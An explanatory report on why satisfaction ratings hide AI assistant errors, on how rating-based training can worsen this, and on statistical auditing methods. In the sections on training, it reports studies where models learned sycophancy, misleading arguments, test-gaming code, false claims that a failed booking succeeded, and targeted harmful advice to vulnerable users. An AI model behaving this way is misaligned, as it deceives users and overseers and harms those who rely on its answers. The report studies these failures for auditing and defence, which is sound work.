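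The evidence that a brand makes people miss errors is thin. The Government Digital Service recorded what users believed, but did not show that they accept more wrong answers with a crown logo than without one. The closest experiment is a third one by Shekar and colleagues, who randomly assigned 100 people to be told that the medical answers came from a doctor, an AI, or a doctor with AI assistance. The "doctor" label raised trust in the accurate AI answers but had no detectable effect on trust in the less accurate ones. That is mildly reassuring, though with about 33 people per label the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

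### The effort of checking

Even a user who suspects an error has to decide whether to look into it. Checking pays off if

p × L > c

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, L is what acting on a wrong answer would cost, and c is the cost of checking. (This assumes that a check would reveal the error.) Suppose it takes five minutes to check one of the tax assistant's answers. At the true error rate of 6%, this is worth doing if a mistake would cost more than about 83 minutes of trouble. Someone who believes that only 1% of answers are wrong will check only if a mistake would cost more than 500 minutes. Misplaced trust therefore reduces checking even among people who are perfectly sensible about their time.

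Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about how they use AI assistants. One experienced user looked only at the overall structure of an output and called this "more of a gut check". Another, when short of time, copied and pasted the output without thinking about feedback. Several had to spend extra effort checking whether the papers an assistant cited were real.

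The interviews also help explain why people don't report problems they do notice. Some participants knew a response was wrong but found it hard to explain why. Many repeated the request, started a new chat or did the work themselves. Inexperienced users, including teachers and retired people, often didn't know they could give feedback. Fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations contained any feedback, according to an analysis cited in the study.

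Researchers built a version of the chat interface with six features to help users give feedback and tested it with 20 people, who gave more and better feedback than they did with ordinary ChatGPT. An operator could reasonably copy the idea, but it will help most with errors that users already suspect.

GOV.UK Chat makes answers easier to check by linking to the pages behind them. Users in the later pilots appreciated the links, according to Government Digital Service, but they may not have followed them. A reader who follows a link still has to find the relevant rule and apply it to their own case.

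### Harm that comes later or falls on someone else

Users rate an answer within seconds, but many errors cause harm much later. Ibrahim and colleagues could observe a delayed effect because they followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Participants who used a sycophantic assistant found their conversations more helpful, and felt better after them, than those who used a neutral one. Over the same weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small and the measure was exploratory, but ratings of single conversations, which favored the sycophantic assistant, could not have detected it.

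In other cases the wrong answer harms someone other than the user. An employer might ask the tax assistant about sick pay, get a figure that is too low and be happy with it. The employee loses the money and never sees the conversation. Similarly, in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the person who goes without an apology is the other party to the conflict. In the 2025 version, they found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention that person or consider their point of view.

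Researchers dispute how much of this harm comes from flattery. In an additional study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one conversation with a sycophantic assistant did not make users blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral assistant. This doesn't strictly conflict with Cheng and colleagues' results, because they measured different outcomes. Still, some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the comparison replies, which pushed participants to reconsider.

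### Do skilled users notice more?

Skilled users certainly object more. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, took about 27,000 conversations from a larger release of WildChat, covering May 2023 to July 2025. An AI model graded each user's fluency, meaning skill in working with AI: whether they refined their requests, for example, or questioned the output. Other models labelled the failures, as in the earlier study. After removing two large groups of unusual conversations, Potts and Sudhof compared users at each level:

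| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Share of failures that were invisible | 22.1% | 85.6% |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | about 14 | about 21 |

(The remaining failures were partly visible. The last row is the first multiplied by the third.) Fluent users met more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. Fluency still predicted visible failures after Potts and Sudhof controlled for conversation length and task complexity. But fluent users had only about a third fewer invisible failures per conversation, a much smaller difference than in the share of failures that were invisible.

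Even that figure is uncertain, because AI models judged fluency and failure from the same transcripts. When a user pushes back, the remark makes the user look fluent and also makes the failure visible, so the labeling itself produces some of the relationship between fluency and visible failure. The models also used users' reactions as evidence of failure. A user who silently accepts a wrong answer leaves less evidence, so the true failure rate for the least fluent users may well be higher than 24%.

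A person can be fluent in this sense, and excellent at prompting, but know nothing about capital gains tax. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, by Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), describes how Reddit users caught ChatGPT being sycophantic. Some tested it on things they already knew, and one startup founder gave it deliberately weak business ideas to see whether it would object. Others compared its answers with books, search results or rival models, or noticed that its answer changed with the framing of the question. These checks take knowledge, another source or some persistence. The posts can't show how common the checks are, because people who never noticed the problem wouldn't have posted about it.

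Subject knowledge very probably helps users notice wrong answers, as the earlier evidence from software and surgery suggests. But none of these experiments measures how many more errors an expert would catch than a novice in the same set of answers. Experts can be swayed too. In the medical study, knowing that an answer came from an AI swayed physicians against it. Relying on users' expertise would also do little for a public tax assistant, because most of its users aren't experts.

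### Do warnings help?

General warnings have a weak record. *AI chatbots in public services* (2023), from the UK's Behavioural Insights Team, describes an online experiment in which about 5,000 people looked up information on government web pages, with or without a chatbot. Among people who saw a chatbot that warned about the risks of AI, 59% agreed that AI is trustworthy, the same share as among those who saw a similar chatbot without the warning. Among those who saw no chatbot, 46% agreed. People with access to a chatbot answered the test questions slightly less accurately overall. Those who used it did better, possibly because they were more diligent to begin with.

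The Government Digital Service had more success after trying several kinds of warning. Short warnings on the start page didn't work well enough, and neither did a separate page before the chat. The team then switched to a series of timed messages that explained how AI can state false things confidently, and users had to click "I understand" or "tell me more". Afterwards, just under 80% of research participants understood that the assistant could give inaccurate information. This was much higher than in earlier tests, although the team had asked the question somewhat differently then.

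Knowing that an assistant makes mistakes doesn't help users identify which answers are wrong. In the bell-curve example, a general warning makes users more suspicious of every answer. They might catch 20% of wrong answers instead of 6%, but they would also reject 12% of correct answers instead of 3%. Some users who rejected correct answers would give up a benefit they were entitled to. The satisfaction score would fall by about nine points, almost entirely because of complaints about correct answers.

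Warnings attached to particular answers look more promising. Steyvers and colleagues simulated an assistant that said "I am not sure" only when the model's internal confidence was low, by keeping only the responses whose wording happened to match that confidence. Participants became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own final answers did not improve, because they could know an answer was doubtful without knowing the correct one. Such a warning could still help a claimant who can ring a helpline.

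Nobody has shown that a warning works against sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies distorted people's judgement just as much whether they believed the reply came from an AI or a person. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that future research test warnings about the consequences. Offering a choice of styles is no substitute, since most of their participants tried all three assistants and then chose the one that agreed with them.

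## What happens when a system is trained on its users' ratings?

A misleading satisfaction score does more damage when the developer also uses ratings to train the assistant. Training changes the assistant in whatever way raises its ratings, which can include making errors harder to notice.

### From ratings to rewards

Developers usually begin by training a reward model, a second program that predicts how people will rate an answer. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this for its chatbot. Meta took a million responses from real conversations, labelled each by whether the user had reacted with a heart emoji, and trained a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart. The chatbot then wrote four answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and training made the chatbot more likely to write answers like the top-scoring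 one. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), works similarly but usually relies on paid raters.

Unless the developer adds another reward, nothing in this procedure checks whether an answer is true. By the simple formula S = 1 − e × d, where e is the error rate and d is the share of errors that users notice, the invented tax assistant scores 98.8%. If training halves the error rate to 3%, the score rises to 99.4%, and the number of wrong answers that users accept as correct falls from 4,800 a week to 2,400. If training instead halves the noticing rate to 10%, the score also rises to 99.4%, but users accept 5,400 wrong answers a week. If the noticing rate falls to 10% and the error rate rises to 9%, the score still rises, to 99.1%, even though the assistant has become less accurate.

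Whether training on ratings makes a model's answers better or only makes them look better depends partly on which is easier. To get more tax questions right, the model may need knowledge it doesn't have, whereas a confident tone or a plausible citation may be enough to hide an error. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that people can tell an answer that is sourced from one that only looks sourced only by checking, and that training on preferences skips this expensive step.

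On some questions, users reject correct answers more often than they notice wrong ones (f > d), so wrong answers get better ratings. Suppose claimants reject a correct "you are not entitled" 30% of the time but notice a wrong "you are entitled" only 5% of the time. Users then approve the wrong answer 95% of the time and the correct one 70% of the time, so an assistant trained on these ratings would learn to tell claimants they are entitled.

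This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start optimising it. A high score may partly reflect accurate answers before training, but training can make it mostly reflect the system's skill at winning approval.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse how biased ratings change a model's behaviour. In their idealised version of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, and training doubles the weight of agreement relative to correction. The share of agreeing answers becomes 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.7), or about 46%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the share would rise to about 2%.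 A model that rarely agrees with mistakes is therefore much less affected by the bias.

The researchers tested how often reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions on which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses got the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Choosing the best-scoring response from increasingly large batches made answers more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. The latter result is a point in favour of training on preferences, but a model that had gone through full RLHF was more sycophantic overall than its predecessor.

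Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but haven't tested, that the bias is worse when people rate answers to their own questions, because these raters hold any misconception the question contains. If the conjecture is right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are a riskier training signal than judgements from independent raters.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains fairly candidly how this happened.

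OpenAI trains its models on a mixture of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. For this update it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

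Before launch, the model did well on fixed sets of test questions, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. None of the tests required for deployment measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI launched the model despite the testers' impressions because of the positive signals from users, and later said this "was the wrong call".

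The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI uses thumbs ratings as one of the measures in such tests and had just trained the model partly to earn good ones. A good result could simply mean that the model had learned to get better ratings.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

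How much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and attributes the problem to several changes combined. It does not compare the update with and without the new signal.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before deployment and to block launches over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give expert testers' impressions more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and publish the known limitations of smaller updates. Its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people come to regret, but not with wrong answers that a claimant never discovers, because the claimant will remain satisfied.

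OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes some of these changes in use. It reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early tests with real traffic, sycophantic responses became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. This looks like real progress, but Goodhart's law also applies to the new score. If the same grader was used to train and test the model, some of the improvement may come from the model learning what that grader rewards.

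OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) is vaguer. It reports that the company "changed how we use feedback" but doesn't explain how. It also treats users' return visits as a sign of usefulness, but they are weak evidence of it when users can't check the answers. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model that October, it did publish safety evaluations of the old and new versions side by side.

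By August 2026, OpenAI was also using user feedback to test models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety document for an update to ChatGPT, includes a test built from conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. On these prompts, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol had a factual error rate roughly 60% lower than the earlier GPT-5.5 Instant. This test covers only the kinds of error that users noticed, so it helps that OpenAI also used two other sets of prompts, one of them on medical, legal and financial topics.

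The same document covers emotional reliance but lists no separate test for sycophancy. It also records a significant decline on simulated conversations about self-harm, where the share of acceptable responses fell from 96.7% to 90.1%. OpenAI released the model after seeing no increase in undesirable responses in its tests with real users. This decision differed from the GPT-4o one because those tests examined the responses themselves rather than thumbs ratings, but in both cases OpenAI gave more weight to results from live users than to warning signs from other tests.

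### Wrong answers that became harder to catch

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, directly measured whether training on human approval lowers the noticing rate. They trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

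For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests, because their evaluators also relied mostly on simple tests. They then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten, with bonuses for correct judgements.

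People approved of more answers after training, but the models had barely become more accurate. The noticing rates below are the shares of wrong answers that evaluators did not accept, which includes cases where they were undecided:

| Task and reward | Noticing rate before | Noticing rate after | Rise in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 59.0% | 34.9% | 6.0 points |
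| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 53.3% | 29.8% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 70.4% | 52.1% | 14.3 points |

With the first reward, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. They hadn't become lazier, since readers used their full three minutes both times and programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs.

The trained reading model invented or cherry-picked more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. In one case, its program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program was more readable and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

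If training cut the share of the tax assistant's errors that users notice in the same proportion as in the first row of the table, that share would fall from 20% to about 12%. The score would rise to 99.3%, the weekly thumbs-down would drop from 24 to about 14, and users would miss nearly 5,300 errors instead of 4,800.

The models were small and are now old, and the programming reward encouraged shortcuts. The evaluators judged correctness, whereas ordinary users can reward an answer for many other reasons. But the evaluators were capable and were paid to find errors, and most users would probably try less hard. Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and when they were wrong they misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, since the same kind of training worked well with a better reward.

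### Bad behaviour only with the users who reward it

Training can also produce an assistant that treats most people well and a few very badly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct on feedback from users simulated by language models. In each round, the simulated users rated conversations thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the next version directly on those ratings.

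In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give negative feedback when told about it. The assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of travelling.

In a therapy setting, the researchers had most users reward the assistant for sound advice and a small minority reward it for encouraging harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when the minority was 2% of users, the assistant learned to recognise them from background details in the conversation. It encouraged their habits and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice.

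An average score can't reveal this pattern, because the users at risk rate the answers favourably. Suppose the tax assistant learned to give false good news to the 2% of users most likely to welcome it. Those users would rate about 40 answers a week, nearly all favourably, and the overall score would rise slightly. Splitting the ratings by user group wouldn't reveal it either, because the affected group would look the most satisfied.

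Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the model scored about the same after training as before. Mixing in safety training improved the test scores but reduced harmful behaviour only a little, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model stopped lying about a successful booking and instead made subtler attempts to discourage the user.

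The experiment is limited because no real people took part. The researchers designed the feedback to reward harm, and the minority's profiles described them as gullible or dependent, although the effect persisted without that description. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to identify users who reward harm, if such users exist and their messages distinguish them from others. It can't show how many real users would reward harmful advice, or whether sparse real ratings would be enough for a model to learn to identify them.

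### A test with real users

Meta's experiment provides some of the missing evidence. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight training gave to the predicted probability that a user would react to a response with a heart. All three were also rewarded for helpfulness and safety. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

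| | No weight | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. The high-weight version sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both trained versions were more cheerful than the original and asked about half as many follow-up questions. According to the paper's summary, hearts rose "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results show that both declined.

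The 28% gain is also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1% of messages received a heart before, so the extra reactions came to about 28 per 100,000 messages. The helpfulness figures are scores from another reward model, so it is unclear exactly what a 16% drop meant for users. A false statement would be much harder to spot than an extra goodbye that earned the same reward. Han and colleagues did not measure whether false answers became more common, but they found that their heart-predicting model was poor at distinguishing factual responses from non-factual ones.

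### Letting people see the outcome first

One remedy is to delay the rating until the user knows the outcome. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with shopping assistants that could see product details hidden from the customer. When they trained an assistant on simulated ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose while the real value to customers fell. One assistant told a customer who needed an 8K television that two products qualified, when neither did.

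Waiting months for real outcomes would be slow, so the researchers had a language model simulate what happened next and show this to the simulated rater before it judged the conversation. They then recruited 200 people to shop with assistants trained in one of the two ways:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
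| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings alone would have made the two assistants look equally good.

Hindsight will be harder to simulate for tax advice than for the shop, where the true details of every product were available and the outcome was easy to work out. A simulator that lacks the income limit for tax-free childcare will show a parent who earns too much happily receiving the money. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulator do not give the assistant an incentive to deceive, since its answers can't influence the simulated outcome. That is an advantage, but the errors are just as harmful to a parent who relies on the resulting advice.

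### Holding feedback in check

Developers who use ratings reply that feedback is useful as long as other signals limit its influence. Han and colleagues recommend using their model for predicting heart reactions only alongside separate checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. They also found that hearts and helpfulness were generally correlated. Anthropic's preference model, which was trained for more than helpfulness, didn't reproduce the bias in users' thumbs ratings.

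OpenAI still thinks thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. That may be true of ChatGPT in general, but it would be false for the invented tax assistant with f = 3%, where about 70% of thumbs-down ratings are complaints about correct answers.

Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing such agreement. An earlier study they cite found that penalties of this kind reduce sycophancy, but Shapira and colleagues have not yet tested whether their minimal version preserves more of the benefits of training. To use the penalty, a developer must be able to detect agreement reliably and know which beliefs are false.

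How strong a separate accuracy reward has to be depends on f and d. Suppose the developer adds a reward of w to every answer that passes an accuracy check, while a user's approval is worth 1. Suppose also that the check passes all correct answers and catches a share c of wrong ones. On average, a correct answer earns 1 − f + w and a wrong one earns 1 − d + w(1 − c). Training favours the correct answer if

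w × c > f − d

For the question about entitlement, where f was 30% and d was 5%, the right-hand side is 0.25. With a perfect check, any weight above 0.25 is enough. If the check catches only half of the wrong answers, the weight has to exceed 0.5. If it misses the same errors that users miss, c is close to zero and the developer would need an enormous weight.

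## How many answers must an auditor check, and which ones?

An auditor who reads only users' complaints will find very few errors. In a typical week, users of the invented tax assistant notice 1,200 of its 6,000 wrong answers, and only about 24 reach the thumbs-down queue. Reading the whole queue therefore uncovers about one in every 250 wrong answers, and none of those that users can't spot.

### Why complaints are a poor sample

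Ratings are what statisticians call missing not at random, meaning that the chance a rating is missing depends on what the rating would have been. In *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012) asked 5,400 users of Yahoo's internet radio service to rate ten randomly chosen songs each, and compared those ratings with ones the same people had volunteered earlier. The random songs got far fewer 4s and 5s. In a survey, 94% of the listeners said they very often rated songs they loved, while 37% said they very often rated songs they felt neutral about.

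The volunteered ratings there were too favourable, partly because listeners could steer the service towards music they liked. Ratings of AI assistants may instead be too unfavourable, since annoyed users rate more, and the ratings alone don't show the size of the bias. In simulations by Morandi and Viswanathan, the raw share of positive ratings differed from the true share of satisfactory answers by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when they supplied rough figures for how often users leave a thumbs-up and how heavily thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up. Without those figures, the corrected estimates were still off by 22 to 33 points.

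Checking only the complaints adds a second problem, which medical researchers call verification bias. It arises when people get a definitive test only if a cheaper test is positive. For example, doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only to men whose blood test is above a threshold, so they know little about cancers in men below it. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, the blood test appears to catch a larger share of cancers than it does. Researchers often overlook this bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies.

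For the tax assistant, a thumbs-down is the quick test for a wrong answer. If users reject 3% of correct answers, the 2,000 weekly ratings include about 80 thumbs-down, 24 of them on wrong answers. An auditor who checks only those 80 will conclude that users caught every error, when they actually caught 20%.

To find this out, the auditor must also check some approved answers. Suppose they check 200 of the 1,920 answers with a thumbs-up and find 10 wrong. At that rate, about 96 of the 1,920 are wrong, so users flagged 24 of about 120 wrong answers, or 20%. But the sample could easily have contained 5 wrong answers or 15 by chance, which would have changed the estimate to 33% or 14%. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies*, a simulation study of the same problem in medical testing, found such corrections inadequate when there are few false negatives, which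 here are the wrong answers that users approved. Sampling from all the answers, regardless of rating, is simpler.

### What a random sample can establish

In a simple random sample, every answer has the same chance of selection. Assume for now that the auditor can tell whether a sampled answer is wrong. If a share p of n checked answers is wrong, the usual 95% interval for the error rate is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

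An auditor who finds 24 errors in 400 answers estimates the error rate at 6% ± 2.3 points, or roughly 3.7% to 8.3%. (About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the true rate.) For the tax assistant, that means between 3,700 and 8,300 wrong answers a week. Even the low end is well above the error rate of about 1% that someone might infer from the 98.8% satisfaction score. But the sample is too small to distinguish an error rate of 5% from one of 7%.

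The number of checks needed hardly depends on traffic. An assistant that gave a million answers a week would need the same 400 checks for the same precision. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many checks, so with 1,600 the interval is 4.8% to 7.2%.

The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many observations roughly follow a bell curve. The formula can be badly wrong for small samples. If an auditor checks 50 answers and finds no errors, the formula gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which would mean that the assistant certainly makes no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which gives 0% to 7.1% here. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares methods on simulated and real test results and also recommends Wilson for right-or-wrong data.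 For 24 errors in 400 answers, Wilson gives 4.1% to 8.8%, and the choice of method matters much less at that sample size.

### Failures too rare for a random sample

If failures occur at rate p, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so an auditor who finds no failures in n checks can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. A surgeon whose first 30 operations are without complications can only rule out a complication rate above 10%.

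Suppose the tax assistant has a dangerous failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers, or ten times a week. To rule out a rate that high, an auditor must check 30,000 answers and find no failures. At five minutes each, that takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. The assistant's failure rate also has to be much lower than 1 in 10,000 to pass. At 1 in 10,000, the auditor would expect three failures in 30,000 checks. Even at 1 in 100,000, there would be a 26% chance of at least one failure.

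The bound 3/n is the highest failure rate that fits the evidence fairly well, not the most likely one. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious figures can distort later calculations. Suppose an auditor makes 400 clean checks in each of ten topics, and each topic gets 10,000 answers a week. Each topic's bound is 0.75%, or 75 failures a week, so the ten bounds add up to 750. But the 4,000 clean checks together bound the overall rate at 0.075%, which is 75 failures a week across all ten topics. Winkler and colleagues prefer to combine the data with an honest prior estimate, though an operator and an auditor may well disagree about that estimate.

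### Checking some kinds of answer more often

The users with halting English send 2% of the questions, so a random sample of 400 answers contains only about 8 to them. If 4 of the 8 are wrong, the Wilson interval for that group's error rate runs from 22% to 78%. Stratified sampling avoids this by dividing the answers into groups, or strata, and taking a separate random sample from each. To get the overall error rate, the auditor weights each stratum's rate by its share of all answers.

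Suppose the auditor checks 100 answers to users with halting English and finds 50 wrong, then checks 300 other answers and finds 15 wrong. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of all answers gives an overall estimate of 0.02 × 50% + 0.98 × 5%, or 5.9%. Dividing 65 errors by 400 checks would give 16%, which is too high because the sample deliberately overrepresents the small group. The interval for the small group shrinks to about 40% to 60%, while the overall interval widens only from ±2.3 to ±2.4 points.

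An auditor could sensibly divide the tax assistant's answers by topic, language and stakes. But twenty topics, five languages and three levels of stakes make 300 strata, so a sample of 400 allows little more than one check in each. The auditor has to choose a few divisions in advance, and may choose the wrong ones.

Weighted sampling extends the idea to any signal that an answer looks suspicious. Suppose software flags 10,000 of the week's answers. The auditor checks one in 100 of the flagged answers and one in 300 of the rest, and counts each error as the inverse of its chance of selection:

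| | Answers | Checked | Wrong | Each stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 100 | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Not flagged | 90,000 | 300 | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |

The estimate is 6,000 errors, or 6%. As long as every answer has some chance of selection, the estimate is unbiased (correct on average over many samples), even if the flag is poor. The auditor finds 40 errors to study instead of the 24 expected from a random sample, and the interval narrows to ±2.0 points.

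The method is less dependable for rare failures. Suppose the software flags only 1,000 answers and catches eight of the ten dangerous ones. The auditor checks all 1,000 and finds the eight, then checks 300 of the remaining 99,000 and almost certainly misses the other two. If the auditor does find one, it counts as 330, and the estimate jumps from 8 failures to 338. The estimate is still correct on average, but any single week's figure could be badly wrong.

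### Estimating rare failures with fewer checks

Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 precisely takes about 10 million runs by ordinary sampling, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. They reduced that number by exploiting the fact that failures cluster. They gave three fairly small models school maths problems, each with about 100,000 variants made by changing names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of one model's failures came from variants containing the fraction 2/7.

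Their software learned from early failures which variants to try more often, and weighted each result to keep the estimate unbiased. In the best case, this took 156 times fewer runs than ordinary sampling, but in one of the weaker cases the reduction was less than fourfold. The researchers knew every right answer and could list every possible input, whereas tax questions arrive in free text and an auditor would have to guess which features matter.

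A model can also fail on a given question only occasionally. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several small models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but when it answered each one 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. An audit that tries each question once will miss most failures of this kind.

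Angell and colleagues estimated such small probabilities by altering the model's internal activity so that bad answers became more common. They then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it, relative to the altered one. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, but the researchers tested this on only 20 leading questions for each, with two small models. The method requires access to the model's weights and relies on an AI judge to recognise the failures.

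*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model and uses more of the budget on partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

All these shortcuts work only if whatever guides the search covers the relevant failures. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a forum post, mixes the model under test with a second model that fails more often. A commenter objected that if the second model's only insult is "numbskull", the mixture will never reveal how often the first model says "buffoon".

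### Forecasting failures that testing has not produced

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that testing has not yet produced. They start from each question's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour on any one try. A question that has never failed can still have a measurable probability, and the highest probabilities tend to grow predictably with the number of questions. If Q(n) is the probability that one question in n exceeds, then

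log(1/Q(n)) ≈ C × n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest test questions.

Suppose one test question in 100 fails at a rate of at least 1 in 10,000 tries (10⁻⁴), and one in 1,000 fails at a rate of at least 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³). The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in the number of questions, it will be about 1.69 at one question in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then fail about once in 49 tries.

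In their main test, the researchers generated 100,000 requests for help with each of 19 dangerous substances. They used up to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast for 90,000. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The average error was still about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have been off by much more.

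These forecasts assume that the test questions and later questions come from the same source. When a real assistant is deployed, some dangerous kinds of question may be too rare to appear in the test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to toxic prompts from WildChat and forecast the highest chance that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

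The proposed remedy is to train the model so that its worst cases follow the forecast more closely. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared error by factors of 14 and 60. A developer could try this, but an outside auditor cannot retrain the model. It seems wise to investigate when such a forecast is high, but not to be reassured when it is low.

### Severity and frequency

A wrong office address and a lost benefit count equally in an error rate. Suppose ten of the tax assistant's 6,000 weekly errors each cost a family £5,000, for instance by encouraging parents to accept a pay rise that ends their childcare support, and the other 5,990 cost £5 each. The ten errors then cost £50,000 in total and the rest about £30,000, but a random sample of 400 answers has only a 4% chance of including any of the ten.

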